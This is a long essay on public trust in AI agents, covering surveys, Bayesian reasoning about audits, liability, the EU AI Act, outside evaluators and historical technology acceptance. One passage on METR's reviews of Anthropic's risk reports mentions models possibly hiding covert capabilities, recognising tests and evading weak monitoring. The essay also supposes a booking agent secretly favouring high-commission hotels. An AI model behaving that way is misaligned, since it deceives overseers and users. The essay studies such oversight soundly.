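Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to suggest a restaurant. A good suggestion saves 20 minutes of searching and a bad one wastes five, so the assistant is worth asking if it is right more than 20% of the time. For a question about visas, a right answer saves two hours, but a wrong one ruins a trip that took 60 hours of work to pay for, so the assistant would have to be right more than about 97% of the time. A traveller who thinks it is right 70% of the time should use it for restaurants and not for visas. That traveller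 may well tell a pollster they don't trust AI much, even though they use it every week.

People seem to distinguish between using AI and letting it make decisions. In December 2025, YouGov found that 35% of American adults used AI tools at least weekly, but 68% would not let AI act without their specific approval. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but that they were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them. When Gillespie and colleagues asked employees how much say AI should have in managers' decisions about matters such as hiring and pay, only 12% wanted it to have more say than people.

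The stakes are only part of the explanation. People were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than in the other applications, although mistakes there can be fatal. The description they read said doctors use the system to inform their decisions, so they may have relied on the doctor to catch its errors. Some of Beacock and colleagues' participants also used chatbots for serious matters, such as translation in a legal practice. Sometimes other people would bear most of the loss. Almost half of the employees who used AI had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public AI tool, where a leak would hurt their employer and its customers more than themselves.

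The popularity of chatbots is weak evidence that people will accept information agents that act for them. A traveller who follows a chatbot's bad restaurant tip has one disappointing dinner. If the same software can pay for a flight, the traveller needs to trust it far more, or needs a firm limit on how much they can lose.

### Missing alternatives

People may also use a system they distrust because they have no better option. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering problems, one written by a person and one by an AI model. Some of the explanations were incorrect. The students first judged them without knowing the source, then with accurate labels in one round and swapped labels in another, and explained their reasoning aloud.

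The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, because the staff knew the subject and where learners go wrong. But the students avoided asking staff for help, for fear of bothering them or looking incompetent. They doubted AI's accuracy but used it anyway, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option when they were stuck at two in the morning.

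Extending the earlier calculation shows how someone can sensibly prefer the source they trust less. Suppose a right answer saves a student 60 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30. If AI is right 60% of the time, asking it saves 24 minutes on average. Asking a teaching assistant who is right 95% of the time saves 55.5 minutes. But if the embarrassment of asking the teaching assistant feels as bad as losing 40 minutes, their help is worth only 15.5 minutes, and the student will ask the AI. Neither a more accurate AI nor more scepticism about AI would reduce this embarrassment.

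Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education, with trust depending on judgements of competence and reliance on access and social discomfort. Their evidence can't establish this, because it comes from eight students, recruited through class forums and referrals, who described their habits but were not observed. NORC's figures also count against full independence, since 80% of daily users trusted AI's information, compared with 20% of people who never used it. Both studies fit the more modest conclusion that trust usually makes people more likely to rely on a system, but that convenience and privacy can outweigh it when the better source is unavailable, expensive or embarrassing to ask.

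The same reasoning may apply to people with fewer resources. Beacock and colleagues found that participants with unpredictable lives and little support from family or institutions tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and report larger gains. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may seem more beneficial in emerging economies because it fills gaps in services such as healthcare. Neither study examined whether people would stop using AI if they could see a doctor or ask a friend, which would be the most direct test of this explanation.

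### Pressure to keep up

Pressure to use AI corresponds to social influence in UTAUT. In the global survey, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI at work. These employees may use a system even though they doubt its answers. If they are also short of time, they may use its output unchecked, as many others do.

However, Gillespie and colleagues do not report whether employees who worried about being left behind used AI more, so that worry may not explain their use. Comparing groups suggests that pressure accounts for some use but far from all of it. While 83% of students regularly used AI for their studies and 58% of employees regularly used it at work, 37% of people who were neither working nor studying still used it regularly in their personal lives, without pressure from an employer or exams. The difference may also overstate the effect of pressure, because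 this last group includes many pensioners, and older people use AI less for other reasons.

### Distrust of companies and fears for society

Perhaps people trust the software enough to use it but distrust the companies behind it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, in which 49% used chatbots but 59% did not trust companies to manage AI responsibly. The contrast is sharpest among young adults. In NORC's survey, 73% of those aged 18 to 29 used AI in their personal lives and 55% trusted its information at least to some extent. In Gallup's survey a few months later, only 20% of the same age group trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 30% in 2025.

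This can only be part of the explanation, because half of American adults also had little or no trust in AI's information. When YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Americans about AI, more of them mentioned distrust of its information than of the companies that make it. About a third discussed corporate responsibility, and their distrust was about as strong as the distrust of AI's information. Many people seem to distrust both, and the remedies differ, since a more accurate model would not reassure a customer who expects the company to sell their data.

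Other people expect AI to harm society but use it because their own choice makes almost no difference to that harm. A traveller who stops asking a chatbot for restaurants loses all of its help without making travel agents' jobs any safer. Someone can therefore use AI every day and still wish it did not exist. One of Beacock and colleagues' participants described feeling powerless about AI's effects on society, saying, "I can't stop it."

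The Annenberg Public Policy Center's results fit this account. Its heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, were more hopeful than others about AI's overall effect on the country, with 29% expecting it to be positive and 29% negative. But 69% of them expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security, compared with 68% of people who had not used AI at all, so this fear does not seem to be what keeps people from using it. People who cannot prevent a harm by changing their own behaviour may want someone to prevent it for everyone, and 63% of the heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

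## Can audits, laws and accountability give people good reason to trust an agent?

People who want the government to regulate AI want someone to check what they cannot check themselves. A traveller cannot test a booking agent on a thousand trips or read its owner's contracts with hotels. An auditor could do both, a law could require the audit, and a court could make the company pay when the agent fails. How much these checks should reassure the traveller depends partly on whether the traveller is trusting the software or the people behind it.

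### Trust in software and trust in people

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. Trusting someone means depending on their goodwill as well as on what they will do, which is why broken trust can feel like betrayal. Baier gave the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. She observed that if he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have let them down.

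If trust requires goodwill, people can rely on software but not trust it. The philosopher Mark Ryan defended this conclusion for AI in 2020. He accepted that AI can satisfy accounts that define trust as a rational expectation of good performance, but he thought those accounts described reliance. He held that a trusted party must be able to care about the person trusting it or be responsible for its own actions, and that AI can do neither. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2018 that trust is a relationship between peers, and that nobody should need to trust AI because developers can build it so that people remain accountable for it.

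Ryan also worried that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it. This happened in a case against Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. When the passenger sought the money, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected it, and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

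Defenders of trust in machines reply that trust does not require goodwill. C. Thi Nguyen (2022) describes trust as an unquestioning attitude. A climber who trusts a rope has stopped wondering whether it will hold and can concentrate on the rock. This fits delegation, since an agent saves little time if its user keeps wondering what it is doing. Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion (2023) argue that something is trustworthy if it tends to meet its obligations, and that a machine's obligations come from its function. On this view, a booking agent's function is to book what its user asked for, so it can be more or less trustworthy without having goodwill.

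The disagreement is partly about the word "trust". Lee and See's definition covers machines because it requires only that people expect an agent to help them, and Ryan could call that expectation reliance without disputing any of their evidence. But he and Bryson are right that software cannot pay compensation, and the company can replace the model behind an agent overnight. Tests of the agent therefore give the traveller only part of the evidence they need. They also need to know what the company would gain or lose from a bad booking.

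### What a passed audit is worth

Assurance is evidence about a system from monitoring, audits, standards or outside evaluators. It matters most to people who cannot inspect the system. A passed audit should reassure them less if the auditor often passes systems that should fail.

Suppose that 60% of booking agents are safe, and that an auditor passes 95% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. Of 1,000 agents, 600 are safe, and 570 of those pass. The other 400 are unsafe, and 120 of those pass. A traveller who learns that an agent passed should be 570/690, or 83%, sure that it is safe. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same result:

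P(safe | pass) = (0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30) = 0.83

If the auditor passes 90% of the unsafe agents (360 of them), a pass raises the traveller's belief that the agent is safe only from 60% to 61%. The two auditors might issue identical certificates.

The strict auditor's failures are even more informative than its passes. Only 30 of the 310 agents that fail are safe, so the traveller should be only about 10% sure that a failed agent is safe. Averaged over all 1,000 agents, the traveller's belief that an agent is safe is still 60%. Honest auditing therefore moves trust from worse agents to better ones and cannot make people trust every agent more.

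If a certification scheme is badly run, its certificate can even be a sign that the holder is less trustworthy. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards did not keep them out.

### Independence, access and freedom to publish

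An auditor that depends on a company for its income has a reason to be lenient, and one that sees only what the company selects will miss flaws elsewhere. If the company controls publication, it can commission several audits and release the most flattering. The table shows how each problem would affect the example.

| Audit | Safe agents that pass | Unsafe agents that pass | Belief after a pass |
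| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict, with full access | 95% | 30% | 83% |
| Strict, but unable to see the flaws of half the unsafe agents | 95% | 62.5% | 70% |
| Three strict audits, of which the company publishes only a pass | Almost 100% | 66% | 70% |
| Lenient | 95% | 90% | 61% |

In the second row, agents with hidden flaws pass as often as safe ones. If the three auditors make their mistakes independently, as in the third row, an unsafe agent fails all three only 34% of the time.

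Control over publication also affects what people can learn from a missing audit result. If every agent has had one strict audit and the traveller knows it, a missing result means that the agent failed. If half the companies never commission an audit, regardless of how good their agents are, the traveller can't tell whether an agent with no published result failed or was never audited. A missing result should then leave the traveller 48% sure that the agent is safe.

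AI evaluators have begun to write standards for third-party evaluations. METR (2025), a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, reports that its staff contributed to one of these, AEF-1, which covers independence, access and transparency.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's own work shows how hard it is to secure all three conditions. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

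An evaluator's disagreements with a developer are informative, because an evaluator that always agreed would be like the lenient auditor in the table. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had narrow access and worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. They attributed the low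 risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, so an unsafe system might have passed. Access to the internal report mattered even in this light review, because examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

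A risk that is low because models have limited capabilities may rise as they improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and might recognise tests more often. The company had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

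Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much wider access for a METR team. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the withheld information and publish their reasoned conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

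A METR assessment from November shows how much redactions can matter. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and between August and October it saw test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic's public report in August had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

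Readers learned of this difference only because METR had access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that a redaction mattered without revealing what it covered. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR agreed in its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

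Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that they should not trust METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR depends on donations, although AI companies also give it free use of their models. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest.

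Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, but METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it does not simply approve whatever the company does. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors over findings it dislikes, because the law put them there. METR can publish a warning, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

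In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Even a strict assessor would miss a flaw outside the agreed scope, and after a long delay customers might already be using a newer model. Because METR works with both companies, a blind spot in its methods could affect both.

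These reviews mostly cover catastrophic risks, and none of METR's reviews of Anthropic has tested whether a booking agent favours the hotels that pay the highest commission. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the reviews are evidence about a different contract from the one a traveller relies on. The traveller needs someone to audit the travel company's finished product, including the instructions and business arrangements that the model's developer never sees.

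### Liability

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent mistakes even when no auditor is looking, and that reason is stronger when the company pays for more of the damage. Suppose a wrong booking costs a traveller $500, but only one affected traveller in ten makes a successful claim. The company then expects to pay $50 per mistake, so it has a financial reason to spend only up to $50 on preventing each one, although spending up to $500 would be worthwhile for travellers and the company together. Air Canada's passenger pursued a small sum through a tribunal, where many people would have given up.

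A company can also accept liability voluntarily, which can help customers judge its agent. Suppose two companies consider promising customers $500 for every wrong booking. One company's agent gets 2% of bookings wrong and the other's gets 10% wrong, so the promise would cost them on average $10 and $50 per booking, respectively. If customers will pay $20 more per booking for the guarantee, only the company with the better agent profits from offering it. Customers can then infer something about the agent's quality without inspecting it, as long as the company can afford to pay and the guarantee has few exceptions.

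The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so a traveller whose agent bought the wrong ticket would still have to use contract or consumer law.

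### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. That is probably the Act's main requirement for an ordinary booking agent.

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including preparing technical documentation. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks to society, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

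The Act's longest list of duties applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Travel booking is not on the list of high-risk uses. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, and achieve suitable accuracy and security. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until as late as December 2027.

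For most uses on that list, the provider checks its own compliance. Providers must involve an outside body mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside approval. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which makes its declaration of compliance more credible than an ordinary advertisement. The declaration is still weaker evidence than a strict outside audit, because the provider is judging its own system and has the most to gain from a pass.

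### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) object that the EU's AI Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The EU presents the Act as a way to promote trustworthy AI, but its rules mainly address whether a system's remaining risks are acceptable. That means judging whether the benefits justify the possible harm, and the Act leaves much of that judgement to companies and experts. Citizens' trust also depends on what they think of the institutions that use and regulate the system. Laux and colleagues doubt that a law can engineer this trust, and they warn that people's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

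In the booking example, a traveller may accept a 2% chance of a wrong hotel because the agent is cheap, while believing that the company would happily cheat them. A regulator might accept the same risk because the losses are small. Neither judgement shows that the agent serves its user. A pass also doesn't show how far a system exceeds the minimum, which people need to know to decide how much to trust it. Mehrotra and colleagues raise a related concern in their review of 43 papers on AI ethics, concluding that people with the power to define trustworthiness shape what it means.

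The objection weakens the law's promise more than it weakens the case for the duties the law imposes. A requirement to keep logs can make an agent more trustworthy even if no customer has heard of it. But compliance doesn't prove that customers ought to trust the agent, and their continued distrust isn't necessarily due to ignorance.

### A game between users, developers and regulators

Rules also need someone to enforce them. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Zainab Alalawi and colleagues (2024) modelled the incentives with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because others copy them. Users choose whether to trust an AI system, developers whether to pay the extra cost of making it safe, and regulators whether to pay for enforcement. In the model, safe systems and trust emerge only if regulators have an incentive to enforce the rules.

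Governments can create that incentive by rewarding effective regulators. In the model, this produces some safety and trust, as long as the system is not too risky for users. Users can also create it by trusting AI only when they know the regulator is effective. This works as long as enforcement does not cost too much.

A simpler game, with invented figures, shows where such conditions come from. A developer saves $1 million by cutting corners but pays a $5 million fine if the regulator inspects it, so cutting corners pays only if the chance of inspection is below 20%. An inspection costs the regulator $100,000, and catching an offender is worth $1 million to it in funding or reputation, so inspecting is worthwhile only if more than 10% of developers are cutting corners.

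These incentives keep the share of unsafe developers around 10%. If the share rises, the regulator inspects more and developers become more careful. If it falls, inspections cost the regulator more than they bring in, so the regulator inspects less and developers become less careful.

Whether users should trust an agent then depends on what they could lose. They should trust it if the share of unsafe developers is below *B*/(*B* + *L*), the same rule that decides when an assistant is worth asking, where *B* is now the gain from a safe agent and *L* the loss from an unsafe one. For a traveller who gains $20 from a safe agent and loses $50 from an unsafe one, the limit is 29%, so the traveller should trust the agent. If the possible loss is $500, the limit is 3.8%, and the traveller should not. To change that second result, the regulator would have to gain at least $2.6 million from each offender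 it caught, or cut the cost of an inspection to about $38,000.

A larger fine would not reduce corner-cutting in this game. If the fine doubled to $10 million, a 10% chance of inspection would be enough to deter developers, so the regulator would inspect half as often and the same share of developers would cut corners. A legal duty to inspect a quarter of developers every year, whatever the regulator found, would work better. Even with the original fine, the expected penalty would be $1.25 million, so cutting corners would never pay. Real developers have other motives and inspectors miss things, but the game gives a reason to prefer fixed inspection duties to enforcement that depends on how many offenders the regulator expects to catch.

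### What the public asks for

Users can reward good regulators only if they know about them. In the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 83% of people did not know of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their country. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. The EU AI Act was already in force in the Czech Republic, but its first duties did not apply until February 2025, just after the survey ended.

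Even so, seven in ten people thought regulation was necessary, while 43% thought existing safeguards were adequate. In Finland, 86% wanted regulation and only 23% were satisfied with existing safeguards. In India, 48% wanted regulation and 73% were satisfied.

Gillespie and colleagues also asked whether various forms of assurance would make people more willing to trust an AI system. On average, 83% agreed.

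| Assurance | Would be more willing to trust |
| --- | --- |
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train employees in safe use | 84% |
| People can correct or override the system | 84% |
| Laws or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| The system meets international standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable for problems | 82% |
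| An independent third party provides assurance | 74% |

Third-party assurance came last by eight points. The survey had no question about why, but the Bayes example suggests that people had little reason to update their beliefs because they did not know who the third party would be or how often it passed bad systems. They may also find an opt-out or an override easier to picture. KPMG, which sells assurance services, helped to fund the survey, but the university team conducted it independently, and the low score for third parties does not favor KPMG's commercial interest.

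Trust in governments as regulators varies even more. Stanford HAI reports a 2025 Ipsos survey in which 54% of people across 30 countries trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, ranging from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. When Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, 44% did and 47% did not, so the American figure depends partly on the wording.

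Despite low trust in the government, more Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough (41%) than thought it would go too far (27%), according to a survey of all 50 states also reported by Stanford HAI. The rest were unsure. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, sceptical users improve regulation if they reward regulators that do their job, but people who distrust every regulator equally give none of them a reason to improve.

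### Would people act on what they say?

The survey question about assurance was hypothetical, so nobody had to pay more for an audited agent, wait longer for it or give up a convenient one that had no audit. The question also did not measure how much more willing people would be, so someone whose deep distrust would ease only slightly counted the same as someone who would give an agent access to their mailbox.

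Even genuine intentions often have limited effects on behaviour. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined the results of 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do, none of them about AI. Intentions changed by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. If assurance worked similarly, it would change what people do, but by less than it changes what they say they intend to do.

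In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, the share of people who said assurance would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024. Yet employees' use of AI also grew over that period, although perceived safeguards did not improve, so the lack of assurance evidently did not stop them from using it. Assurance may matter more for agents that spend money, since most of this use involved tools whose output people could check.

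A travel company could test this by showing a random half of its customers the result of a real audit before they decide whether to let its agent pay. If those customers used a well-rated agent more and a badly rated one less, the audit would have helped them match their trust to the agent's quality. If they used both more, the audit would have increased their trust regardless of its result.

Customers can benefit from an audit without knowing about it. If an auditor finds that an agent leaks passport numbers and the company fixes the leak, every customer is safer. Airline passengers benefit in the same way from accident investigations they never read.

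## How did earlier technologies win or lose public acceptance?

Airline passengers cannot inspect the engines or test the pilot, yet they take billions of flights a year. Many Europeans still avoid genetically modified food, although scientific reviews have found it no riskier than other food. Information agents that spend money and send messages are too new to have a comparable history, but older technologies and the research on risk they prompted offer some evidence of how the public might accept or reject agents.

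### Risks people choose and risks others impose

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much risk society accepts in return for a benefit. He used accident records instead of asking people, assuming that society had already reached an acceptable balance by trial and error. For each activity, he compared the risk of death per hour of exposure with the estimated benefit in dollars per person. He separated voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power.

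Starr concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also thought acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. These curves cross, so no single ratio separates them. On these figures, each doubling of the benefit would shrink the gap by a factor of about 18. The involuntary curve had only four points, including cars and commercial flights, which many people would call voluntary. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, but another reasonable method gave $100.

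People decide whether to accept an activity by the risk they perceive, which can differ from the actual risk shown in accident records. Starr noticed that more people drove and flew as both became safer, and he saw this as society's judgement that the risk was acceptable. But Otway and Cohen pointed out that Americans' disposable income grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so people may have driven more because they could afford more cars.

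The distinction between chosen and imposed risks has held up better than the number. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies, and found that their judgements depended on how much dread a risk inspired and how unfamiliar it was. Lack of control was part of dread. A traveller who delegates a booking to an agent has chosen the risk, but a colleague whose private emails the agent reads has not, and may reasonably demand a much safer agent, even if nobody can calculate how much safer it should be.

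### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that conflicts over risk come largely from distrust, not from public ignorance or irrationality. He thought technological and social changes were making this distrust worse. To study how trust changes, he and his colleagues gave 103 students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power station near their homes. The students rated how much each item would raise or lower their trust in the station's managers.

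Bad news had a much larger effect than good news, which Slovic called the asymmetry principle. One of his explanations was that an accident is a visible event with a date, while safe operation produces no such event. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the station and have the legal power to close it.

The items differed in importance, which weakens the comparison. People learn more about a station's managers from a concealed accident than from one more quiet year, so a sensible person should react more strongly to the accident. Trust also recovers slowly in the Beta model, even when successes and failures count equally.

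Later studies also found that people's existing opinions affect how they react to news. In two surveys reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002), people's reactions depended on their initial trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Negative events again had more impact overall, most clearly among people with views in the middle, while people with firm views tended to interpret events to fit those views. Since many people have not yet formed a firm opinion of information agents, early scandals could do more damage than later ones.

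### Does trust matter most when people know least?

People can judge some hazards from experience, such as cycling, but have to depend on regulators for others, such as pesticides in food. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, tested whether trust in the authorities therefore matters more for unfamiliar hazards. They asked 91 people to rate the risk and benefit of 25 hazards, how much they knew about each, and how much they trusted the authorities responsible. Trust correlated strongly with judged risk and benefit for hazards people knew little about, but not significantly for those they knew well.

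A much larger replication contradicted this finding, which would have been relevant to information agents because users see so little of what agents do. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) collected 35,310 ratings from 1,070 people on 33 hazards. One standard deviation more trust went with 0.15 standard deviations less perceived risk among people who felt less knowledgeable about a hazard, and 0.18 less among those who felt more knowledgeable.

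The difference is in the opposite direction from the original result, but it is tiny. The safest conclusion is that people who trust the authorities tend to perceive less risk, whether or not they feel informed. Pauer and colleagues also found that this link was slightly stronger among people who felt they lacked control over a hazard, but they had not planned this analysis, and the difference was just as small. None of these studies shows that trust reduces fear, since a person who is already afraid of pesticides may distrust the regulator for allowing them.

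### Civil aviation

Flying became much safer as it became ordinary. The statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Between 1982 and 1986, according to the Manhattan Institute, Americans were already 70 times as likely to die travelling a route by car as on a scheduled airline.

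Part of the improvement came from the way the industry investigates accidents. Under international rules adopted in 1951, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates independently of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. The board publishes its findings but can only recommend changes, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

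Investigations begin after something has gone badly wrong. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier after misunderstanding the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

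The FAA then set up a system for crews to report near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so the FAA soon handed the system to NASA, which removes names from the reports and shares the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

Engines, radar, simulators and cockpit warnings improved as deaths fell, so the fall in deaths does not show how much these institutions contributed. But investigators helped identify which improvements were needed. The growth of air travel also does not show that passengers fly because they trust investigators, since fares fell and incomes rose.

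A dreadful event can damage public confidence in a technology despite its long safety record. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans under-relied on air travel, driving instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year.

Aviation's safeguards can also fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. Boeing had left the system out of pilots' manuals, and the FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, which did not carry American passengers again for over 20 months.

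### Cruise and what it disclosed

Self-driving taxis are more comparable to information agents, because software makes the decisions and the company can change that software at any time. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

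California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* gave as the main grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to Smart Cities Dive, the department said Cruise had at first withheld the part of the video that showed the dragging. Bloomberg's *California Suspends Cruise's Robotaxi Permit in Blow to GM* (2023) reported Cruise's reply that it had shown officials the video several times.

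A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but connection problems may have prevented officials from seeing the dragging clearly. It also found that the employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they wanted regulators to see it for themselves in the video.

This omission raised doubts about everything Cruise reported, not just one manoeuvre. In Lee and See's terms, it was evidence about purpose, whereas the crash was evidence about performance, and later safe driving could do little to repair trust in Cruise's purpose. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so incomplete disclosure was not the only reason Cruise failed.

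### Waymo's expansion and its freeway ban

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, reported on its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023 (Waymo, 2023). By June 2026, the total was 271.3 million miles.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for where its cars drive most. It reports 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Its cars had about three crashes of the second kind, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The count could easily have been one or eight by chance, but even eight would be a reduction of 86%. A few missing cases would matter more, and some might be missing because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown if it cannot obtain the police report.

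The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but there was little data. Injury crashes were down 81% overall, close to Waymo's own figure.

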